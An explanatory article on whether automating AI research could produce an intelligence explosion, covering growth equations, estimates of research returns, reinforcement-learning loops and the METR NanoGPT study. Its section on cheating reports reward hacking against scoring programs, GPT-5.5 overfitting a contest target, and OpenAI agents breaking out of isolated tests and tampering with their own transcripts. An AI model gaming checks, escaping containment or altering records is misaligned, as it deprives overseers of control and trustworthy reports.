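# Human bottlenecks in an intelligence explosion: which steps of AI research and hardware production would have to be automated for AI progress to keep accelerating

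## What is an intelligence explosion, and what goes into making an AI system?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its history, but by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Building an AI system also requires research that people still partly do, large training runs that take months, and chips from factories that take years to build. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating depends on which of these steps AI can take over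 and how much the remaining ones slow the whole process.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the mathematician Irving John Good wrote that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable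 than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good was wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, but his description of the method was fairly accurate. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He also guessed that if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built at all, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

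Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition guarantees that the machine can design a better one, but an explosion needs the process to repeat, with the second machine designing a third and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies this repetition as the implicit part of the argument. Even repetition is not enough. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the previous one did: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and point out that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs into a bottleneck, an input or step whose slow growth limits the whole however fast the rest grows.

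Good's text hints at the second problem. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, and answers that the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He does not discuss who would make the equipment or how long that would take.

### Loops, automation, acceleration and explosion

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which writers use to mean very different things. Ord uses it for any case where AI helps improve AI, even if people still do almost all the work. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. It helps to distinguish four ideas.

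The weakest is a **feedback loop**, in which a system's output becomes part of its later input. Most technologies have one. Better computer chips, for instance, run better software for designing chips, but nobody takes this alone as a sign of an intelligence explosion.

**Full automation of AI research** means that AI does all the research work. Cunningham and colleagues define a related term, "R&D automatability", as the point where AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could pass that point and still employ people because adoption is slow or regulators require it. Full automation also doesn't guarantee a change in the pace of progress. If a laboratory replaced every researcher with an equally fast and able program, it would save on salaries but progress at the same pace.

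**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power for training, stay flat. A single jump does not qualify, such as when a laboratory triples its speed by automating its research and then stays at that speed. Progress that speeds up only because investors buy more chips every year does not qualify either.

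Two papers from September 2026 define **intelligence explosion** differently. Chan and colleagues use the term for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This would happen if capability took 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The infinity comes from the equations, and researchers who use them typically assume that they stop matching the world before that point.

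Whether a case counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. If capability had been doubling every year, then doubled every month for a year and stopped improving, that year would bring twelve years of progress at the old rate. Chan and colleagues would call this an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date, so self-sustaining acceleration need not end in an explosion in the strict mathematical sense. The looser sense is surely the one that matters to people living through it.

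Researchers also disagree about whether an intelligence explosion needs sustained acceleration. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary, at least for an explosion that comes from software alone. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) allow for an explosion without it, since replacing people with AI might make progress much faster in a single step, after which the new pace holds.

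The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. In his analysis, growth to infinity is impossible unless this time rapidly approaches zero. How short the generation time can get depends on what goes into making an AI system.

### From research question to running model

The work starts with a **research question**, such as whether a model would learn more from the same text if its internal layout were different. Coming up with an idea worth testing can take an afternoon or a year. Researchers then **write code** to implement the idea, which typically takes hours or days for a contained task.

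Researchers then run **experiments**, in which they train small or partial models with and without the change and compare the results. A small trial can finish in hours, while one close to full size can occupy many chips for weeks. Most ideas fail at this step, which is meant to filter out the ones that don't work.

While the experiments run, other staff **prepare data**. They collect and filter text, code and images, and build practice tasks for the model. They also use existing models to generate more training material, called synthetic data. This work ends when the developer decides the dataset is good enough.

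The next step is the **training run**. An AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training adjusts these weights, usually in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and each error shifts the weights slightly. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, much as a basketball player improves at free throws by seeing which ones go in. This works best where a program can check the result, for example by testing whether code runs correctly. Researchers call such a signal a verifiable reward.

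Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more. Improving an existing model, through further training or better tools around it, takes much less time.

The next stage is **evaluation and release**, in which developers test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, then install it on servers for customers or their own staff. This often takes weeks, though developers may have to train the model further if the results are bad.

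All of this runs on specialised chips, which must be designed and then manufactured. **Chip design** produces a detailed plan for a circuit with billions of components, and engineers at firms such as Nvidia usually need years to get from first plans to a finished product. In **chip manufacturing**, companies such as TSMC in Taiwan print the circuits onto discs of silicon with machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. Building a new factory takes years, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that an existing factory can begin printing a new design within weeks. Making as many chips as the world already has would then take about 12 months, an estimate they base on the growth of Nvidia's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that the total number of chips doubles every 7 months, so by the same reasoning the wait would now be shorter.

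The finished chips go into a **data centre**, a building with the power supply, cooling and network connections to run thousands of them. Building one commonly takes a year or more. During **operation**, which lasts as long as the chips are worth running, technicians replace whatever breaks.

Software improvements can therefore take effect much faster than hardware improvements. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

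### Three loops

Davidson and colleagues group this chain into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and the other non-hardware parts of AI development, and the resulting systems improve them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the semiconductor industry's research and design work, which makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots produce more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. Data centres fit most naturally in this loop too, since chips need power to run. A software-driven intelligence explosion would need only the software loop, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, while a full-stack intelligence explosion would need all three loops. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this division is somewhat arbitrary. There is also an economic loop, in which better AI earns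 more revenue, which pays for more chips even if people still do all the factory work. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models and consider it self-evident that it already operates at the level of individual firms.

### What the chips are for

Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in operations or in chips. Developers use *training compute* to produce a model's final weights, *experimental compute* to test research ideas in trial runs, and *inference compute* to run finished models, including models that do research. Once a model has been trained, its developer can run as many copies as the developer's chips allow.

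AI developers spend only a small part of their research budgets on the final training run, though it gets most of the public attention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) built on that estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and put the final runs of released models at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of research and development compute. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual operations than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion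 on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Inference compute determines the size of an automated workforce. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million automated researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes AI systems that match top human experts and cost no more to run than today's, so it describes what might happen after research is automated.

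### Elasticity, substitutes and complements

Two ideas from economics help us judge what such a workforce could achieve. The first is *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If a café extends its opening hours by 10 percent and sells 5 percent more coffee, the elasticity of sales with respect to hours is about 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one percent more fertiliser gives 0.5 percent more wheat, and one percent more wheat gives 0.4 percent more bread, then one percent more fertiliser gives 0.2 percent more bread. A feedback loop is a chain that returns to its starting point, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

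In AI, the quantity at the start of the chain is often *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They measure how well a model predicts text, which captures only part of what a modern system can do.

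The second idea concerns how inputs combine. Butter and oil are *substitutes* for frying an egg, because a cook who runs out of one can use the other. Left and right shoes are *complements*, because extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match. Most real inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between bakers and ovens is below 1, a fixed number of ovens eventually caps how much bread a bakery can make, however many bakers it hires. If it is above 1, enough extra bakers can make up for a shortage of ovens.

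Adding researchers may do little to speed up AI progress without more computing power for experiments, just as adding bakers does little without more ovens. Twenty million automated researchers could produce ideas far faster than a fixed stock of chips could test them, unless the researchers also found ways to learn more from smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models to remain useful.

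## When do research gains outrun diminishing returns?

Suppose that AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and assume for now that those chips can run enough experiments. Each software improvement lets the company run more or better automated researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But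 if the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and they keep getting shorter. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation describe the same contest with an equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

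dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is research effort, the number of human or automated researchers adjusted for how good they are. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, doubling the number helps less, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

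Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × E^λ. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Under full automation, E depends on A. If software that is twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers, then E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate becomes k^λ × A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort, so acceleration requires r to exceed 1.

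The same ratio, r, applies to research done by people. If research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, each doubling of effort brings r doublings of software quality. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past data, before anyone has automated the work.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. That makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software alone improves training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They round this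 up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from suddenly having millions of automated researchers. It also can't be extended much past the 17 months, because the equation reaches infinity after about 19. Computational and physical limits would have to bring r below 1 before then.

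The result is very sensitive to r. At r = 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months, so software progress is steady but doesn't accelerate, and nine doublings take about 40 months. At r = 0.8, with β unchanged, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last (4.5 months, then 5.2, 6.0 and 6.8), and nine doublings would take more than six years.

Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is 0.7 but automation has already cut the first doubling to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this gain might be roughly the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined.

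### What past research shows

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed many more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. In the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the two gives an r of about 0.27, close to their estimate of 0.32, so each doubling of research effort brought only about a third of a doubling in productivity. If AI software had returns this low, a software loop would fade quickly.

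Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the US data and found that productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. They also could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish its playing strength and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the growth equation to the full record, allowing for random variation and for a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, and got an r of 0.825,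 with a standard error of 0.15. The choice of method alone moved the estimate from well above 1 to below it, though the lower figure is still statistically compatible with 1.

For four other software fields, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the authors publishing in each field. They started with a deliberately vague assumption about r and narrowed it with the data. The table gives their results, with the range they consider 90 percent likely.

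| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The highest estimate, for logic solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true), has an especially rough basis. Erdil and colleagues started from another paper's finding that better algorithms had helped these solvers at least as much as better hardware. They then assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years and that the algorithms improved at the same rate.

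Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues, who use these estimates in their example, report central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. All three estimates use publication data to measure research effort, so a flaw in that measure could affect them all.

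Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, relying mainly on the computer vision estimate. They also cite a study of algorithms in general, with more mixed results. Close to half of the classes of algorithms in that study barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If future AI relied on very different algorithms, the recent record of machine learning might be a poor guide to its progress.

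### How large would the acceleration be?

When r is above 1, progress speeds up, but how fast it gets and how long it lasts also depend on other factors. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates this for a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to be only about 8 times faster at first, with a range from 2 to 32, because extra researchers duplicate work and a fixed stock of chips limits their experiments. The range is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ran from 2 to 20 times.

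For r, they start from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training can make models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get easy discoveries from working with ever more hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by the time AI had automated the research. Each adjustment is a judgement call. Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

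The simulation also needs a limit on how good software can become. Forethought guesses that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after full automation, based on comparing AI training with human learning and estimating how far human learning falls short of the best possible. In the simulation, r declines steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Even the low end of the range is far beyond the 700-fold gain since 2019 in the efficiency of matching GPT-2, and Forethought calls this part of the model a massive remaining uncertainty.

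From many runs with random values from these ranges, they estimate about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the chances are about 40 and 10 percent. These years count progress from software and hardware together. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

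The initial jump alone could account for most of the one-year result. If software progress became six times faster and stayed at that speed, it would deliver three years of overall progress in one year. Under the simulation's assumptions, the initial jump is at least that large about 60 percent of the time, and large enough for ten years of progress in one year about 17 percent of the time. Both figures exclude any acceleration after the jump, yet they are almost the same as the full results.

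The feedback loop matters more over four months. Three years of progress in four months would need software to improve 18 times faster than it has recently. The initial jump alone reaches that speed about 20 percent of the time, while the full simulation produces three years of progress in four months 40 percent of the time. Ten years of progress in four months would need a 60-fold speed-up, which is more than the simulation allows for the initial jump, so every case that gets there depends on further acceleration.

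Forethought also expects acceleration to build more slowly than in the 17-month example, partly because it uses a λ of 0.6 instead of 1.40. With r still at 1.39, this change delays a tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 37. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers get in each other's way. The data hardly constrain λ. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues found a 90 percent range from 0.29 to 6.02.

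### Why the estimates could be wrong

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. A narrow count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contribute to progress, while a broad one includes people whose work is irrelevant. Because r depends on growth rates, the size of the error matters less than how it changes over time. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If the narrow count leaves out slower-growing fields that contributed, it overstates the growth in effort and makes r look too low. Chan and colleagues think better estimates would need data from AI companies on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

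Another problem is that the estimates for AI measure training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on how much research the resulting systems can do. The equation above assumes that doubling A doubles the effective number of researchers. This holds if A measures how efficiently a model runs, but it is much less certain if A measures how efficiently developers can train one. If each doubling of A is worth c doublings of the workforce, r × c must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, Forethought estimates that c is about 2 if developers use the efficiency to train more capable models. If they use it only to run models with less compute, its figures imply a c between 0.5 and 1. With an r of 1.4, r × c could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.8. c could be higher still, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may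 not be able to replace one brilliant one.

The data also come from years when compute grew rapidly. Some software improvements only help much with a lot of compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on having more chips, which would make estimates of r too high. The error could be large. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held the level of performance fixed. Adjusting an r of 1.4 for that difference lowers it to about 0.8. A shortage of compute for experiments could lower it further.

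The growth equation may not hold at these speeds. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year, while in the 17-month example software improves about 500-fold. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ at 1, a million times as many researchers would make progress a million times faster, even if they needed the answer to one question before they could start on the next. The equation is probably more reliable for predicting whether progress would begin to accelerate than for predicting how fast it would be after nine doublings.

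## Can training loops improve AI without human input?

The growth equation describes what happens once AI does all the research. Some researchers expect people to remain a bottleneck until then, because someone has to supply ideas, examples and judgement. An argument against this view is that training itself can replace much of the human contribution. It rests on five premises:

1. A model can generate its own attempts at a task, so nobody has to show it how.
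2. A program can score those attempts.
3. Training on the scores makes the model better at the task.
4. The better model can produce harder tasks and better training data, which keeps the loop going.
5. AI research consists largely of work that a program can score. Computers can measure a model's loss (its error when predicting text), the speed of a piece of code and the number of tests a model passes.

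If all five hold, a model that practises on scored tasks gets better at AI research, and its research improves the next round of practice. Developers already score models' attempts at tasks and train the models on them. It is still unclear whether models can keep supplying useful tasks and how much of AI research a program can score.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and a program runs each one against a set of tests. Two attempts pass and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the mean score of 0.25, so the passes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these weights.

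No person wrote a solution. The model already produced correct answers a quarter of the time, and the tests identified them. Selecting the correct answers allows a model to improve on its own average output instead of copying it.

The loop needs a supply of new tasks because the model learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. Once all eight attempts at a problem pass, the mean is 1, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem. It also learns nothing if all eight fail.

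Board games meet this requirement automatically. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and played against itself. The rules determined who won, and as the program improved, so did its opponent. Within a day of training it had beaten leading programs at these games. The Chinese company DeepSeek used similar training for its language model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. People still supplied problems, and DeepSeek also trained the released version on some written examples of reasoning.

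By 2026 this was standard practice. Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to synthetic data and to models learning from whether their own attempts succeed. Developers have extended the method from single problems to environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score them. Some closely copy shopping websites, and others give the model a terminal and a file system.

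### Loops that improve code

A model can also improve a program through repeated scoring while its own weights stay the same. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps a population of programs, as described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In each round, a language model changes some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the best survive to the next round. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own models.

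AlphaEvolve's results fed back into AI development. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of code for training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger numbers from a test the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The company warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real training speedup, because the result depends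 heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The estimate also doesn't show how much faster a researcher could make the code in a month.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people had already spent two years on it. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

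METR first estimated the cost of speedups made by humans. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8 percent faster. Combining this with rough estimates for the other records, METR calculated that each 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then had six models try to improve on the record from March 2026. Each agent had five days and 32 H100 chips, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for the models and their experiments.

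GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speedup of about 4 percent.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could achieve 1 percent for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The setup was also inefficient, since experiments used 70 to 90 percent of the money in most runs, though METR doubts a cheaper setup would have increased the final speedup much. The study only tested agents working alone, not how much faster people could work with their help.

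### Why the gains may run out

Cunningham and Shetty compare the search for better algorithms to people and robots picking apples. Their model suggests one reason why AI might achieve a 52-fold gain on one program and only 1.5 percent on another. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. The robot is cheap and quick but can only reach the low branches, while people can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

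h × e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h) × e^(−aX)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, X and Y are spending on people and robots, and a and b measure how quickly people and robots find apples. Spending more on robots shrinks only the first term.

Suppose 100 improvements remain, AI is capable of finding 40 of them, and in each run it finds three quarters of those it can still find. It finds 30 in the first run, 7.5 in the second and about 2 in the third. Even with unlimited spending, it would never find more than 40. This is why adding a second agent helps less than adding a second person, even when one agent is as good as one person.

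The size of the gain depends on how many improvements others have already found. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on his own small training program, it tried about 700 changes in two days, and about 20 of them together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by around 11 percent. On the more thoroughly optimised code from the NanoGPT contest, two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty examine gained only about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. A single human invention from the contest, a training method called Muon, had cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

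In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. Progress sustains itself only if the improvements AI finds extend the next generation's reach far enough to uncover even more improvements. Suppose each extra unit of reach uncovers two improvements. If each improvement adds 0.6 units to the next generation's reach, every unit leads to 1.2 more and the process accelerates. If each adds only 0.4 units, every unit leads to 0.8 more and the process fades.

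Anthropic's and METR's results both show that newer AI models get further. But this progress could come mostly from larger training runs and human research, in which case the loop would not be sustaining itself. AI could also contribute more than the model accounts for, because it can speed up human researchers and because new human ideas can open up improvements that AI can then make. For example, after someone invents a new training method, an agent can tune its settings.

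### Who builds the tasks and the scoring programs?

People still do much of the work around these loops. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process in which a human programmer first writes the instructions, an initial version of the code and the evaluator. This can take a long time. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Anthropic acknowledges that even when Claude agents designed every experiment in an AI safety project, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

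Writing a scoring program is mostly one-time work. The program can then score millions of attempts, and developers can reuse it for later models. Models can also make some tasks themselves, because a problem is often easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers to create a factoring problem, or plant a bug in working software and use the existing tests to check the repair. These tasks can be harder than any the model has solved before.

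But harder tasks are not necessarily useful. A model could get better at factoring numbers without getting better at research. Someone has to choose tasks that build the right skills, and developers evidently still find this expensive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on data, including environments, in the billions of dollars.

### What if a model cheats?

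A scoring program measures only what its author thought to check. If an attempt passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in them, it gets the same +0.75 reward as a real solution, and training makes the exploit more likely in later attempts.

The NanoGPT runs produced mild versions of this problem. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time in the contest, but the maintainer would reject the change because it was fitted too closely to that target. He estimated that he would accept changes that produced about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

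Random variation caused errors too. Training times differ slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. This accounts for all the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

Developers can respond with stricter scoring. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution claimed to make progress, and developers can also hide some tests from the model. AI research has a further check, because a fake improvement should fail to produce a better model. But that check is slow and expensive, and more capable systems may find more elaborate ways around the rules. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Scoring therefore has to keep improving along with the models, and people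 will have to do that work until AI can do it reliably.

### Work that is hard to score

Some parts of AI development give quick, cheap feedback. For example, a developer can learn within minutes whether a change makes a finished model run faster. But it may take millions of dollars' worth of training to find out whether a new design works better at the largest scale. And no program can compute whether a research question is worth asking.

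This unevenness can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total cost by 25 percent. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by just under 50 percent, and no further improvement can cut it by more than half. Some processes also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

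Developers can replace tests that need a lot of compute with ones that need less, such as small training runs whose results predict those of large ones. They can also have AI models judge work that has no exact score, but these judgements can be unreliable. METR's study used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how many hours people had spent on each NanoGPT record. For six records where contributors gave their own estimates, the model's total was about 37 percent lower than theirs. It estimated around 7 hours for one contribution that had taken its author about 40, most of them spent on reading and experiments that left no trace in the final code. A model trained on judgements like these would learn the judge's mistakes.

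### Will human data run out?

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new internet data will appear too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks human data has mattered even more than most accounts suggest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that better data accounts for a large fraction of the progress that extra compute can't explain, which forecasters usually attribute to better algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which he considers practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 in its architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits this almost entirely to a larger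 dataset that closely matches the skills benchmarks measure. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for such datasets, and two leading suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

If Millidge is right, a software loop would have to automate this work as well as the work of researchers. This would also affect estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because they usually measure effort by counting only paper authors. If spending on data has grown faster than the number of authors, research effort has grown faster than those estimates assume, and the true r is lower.

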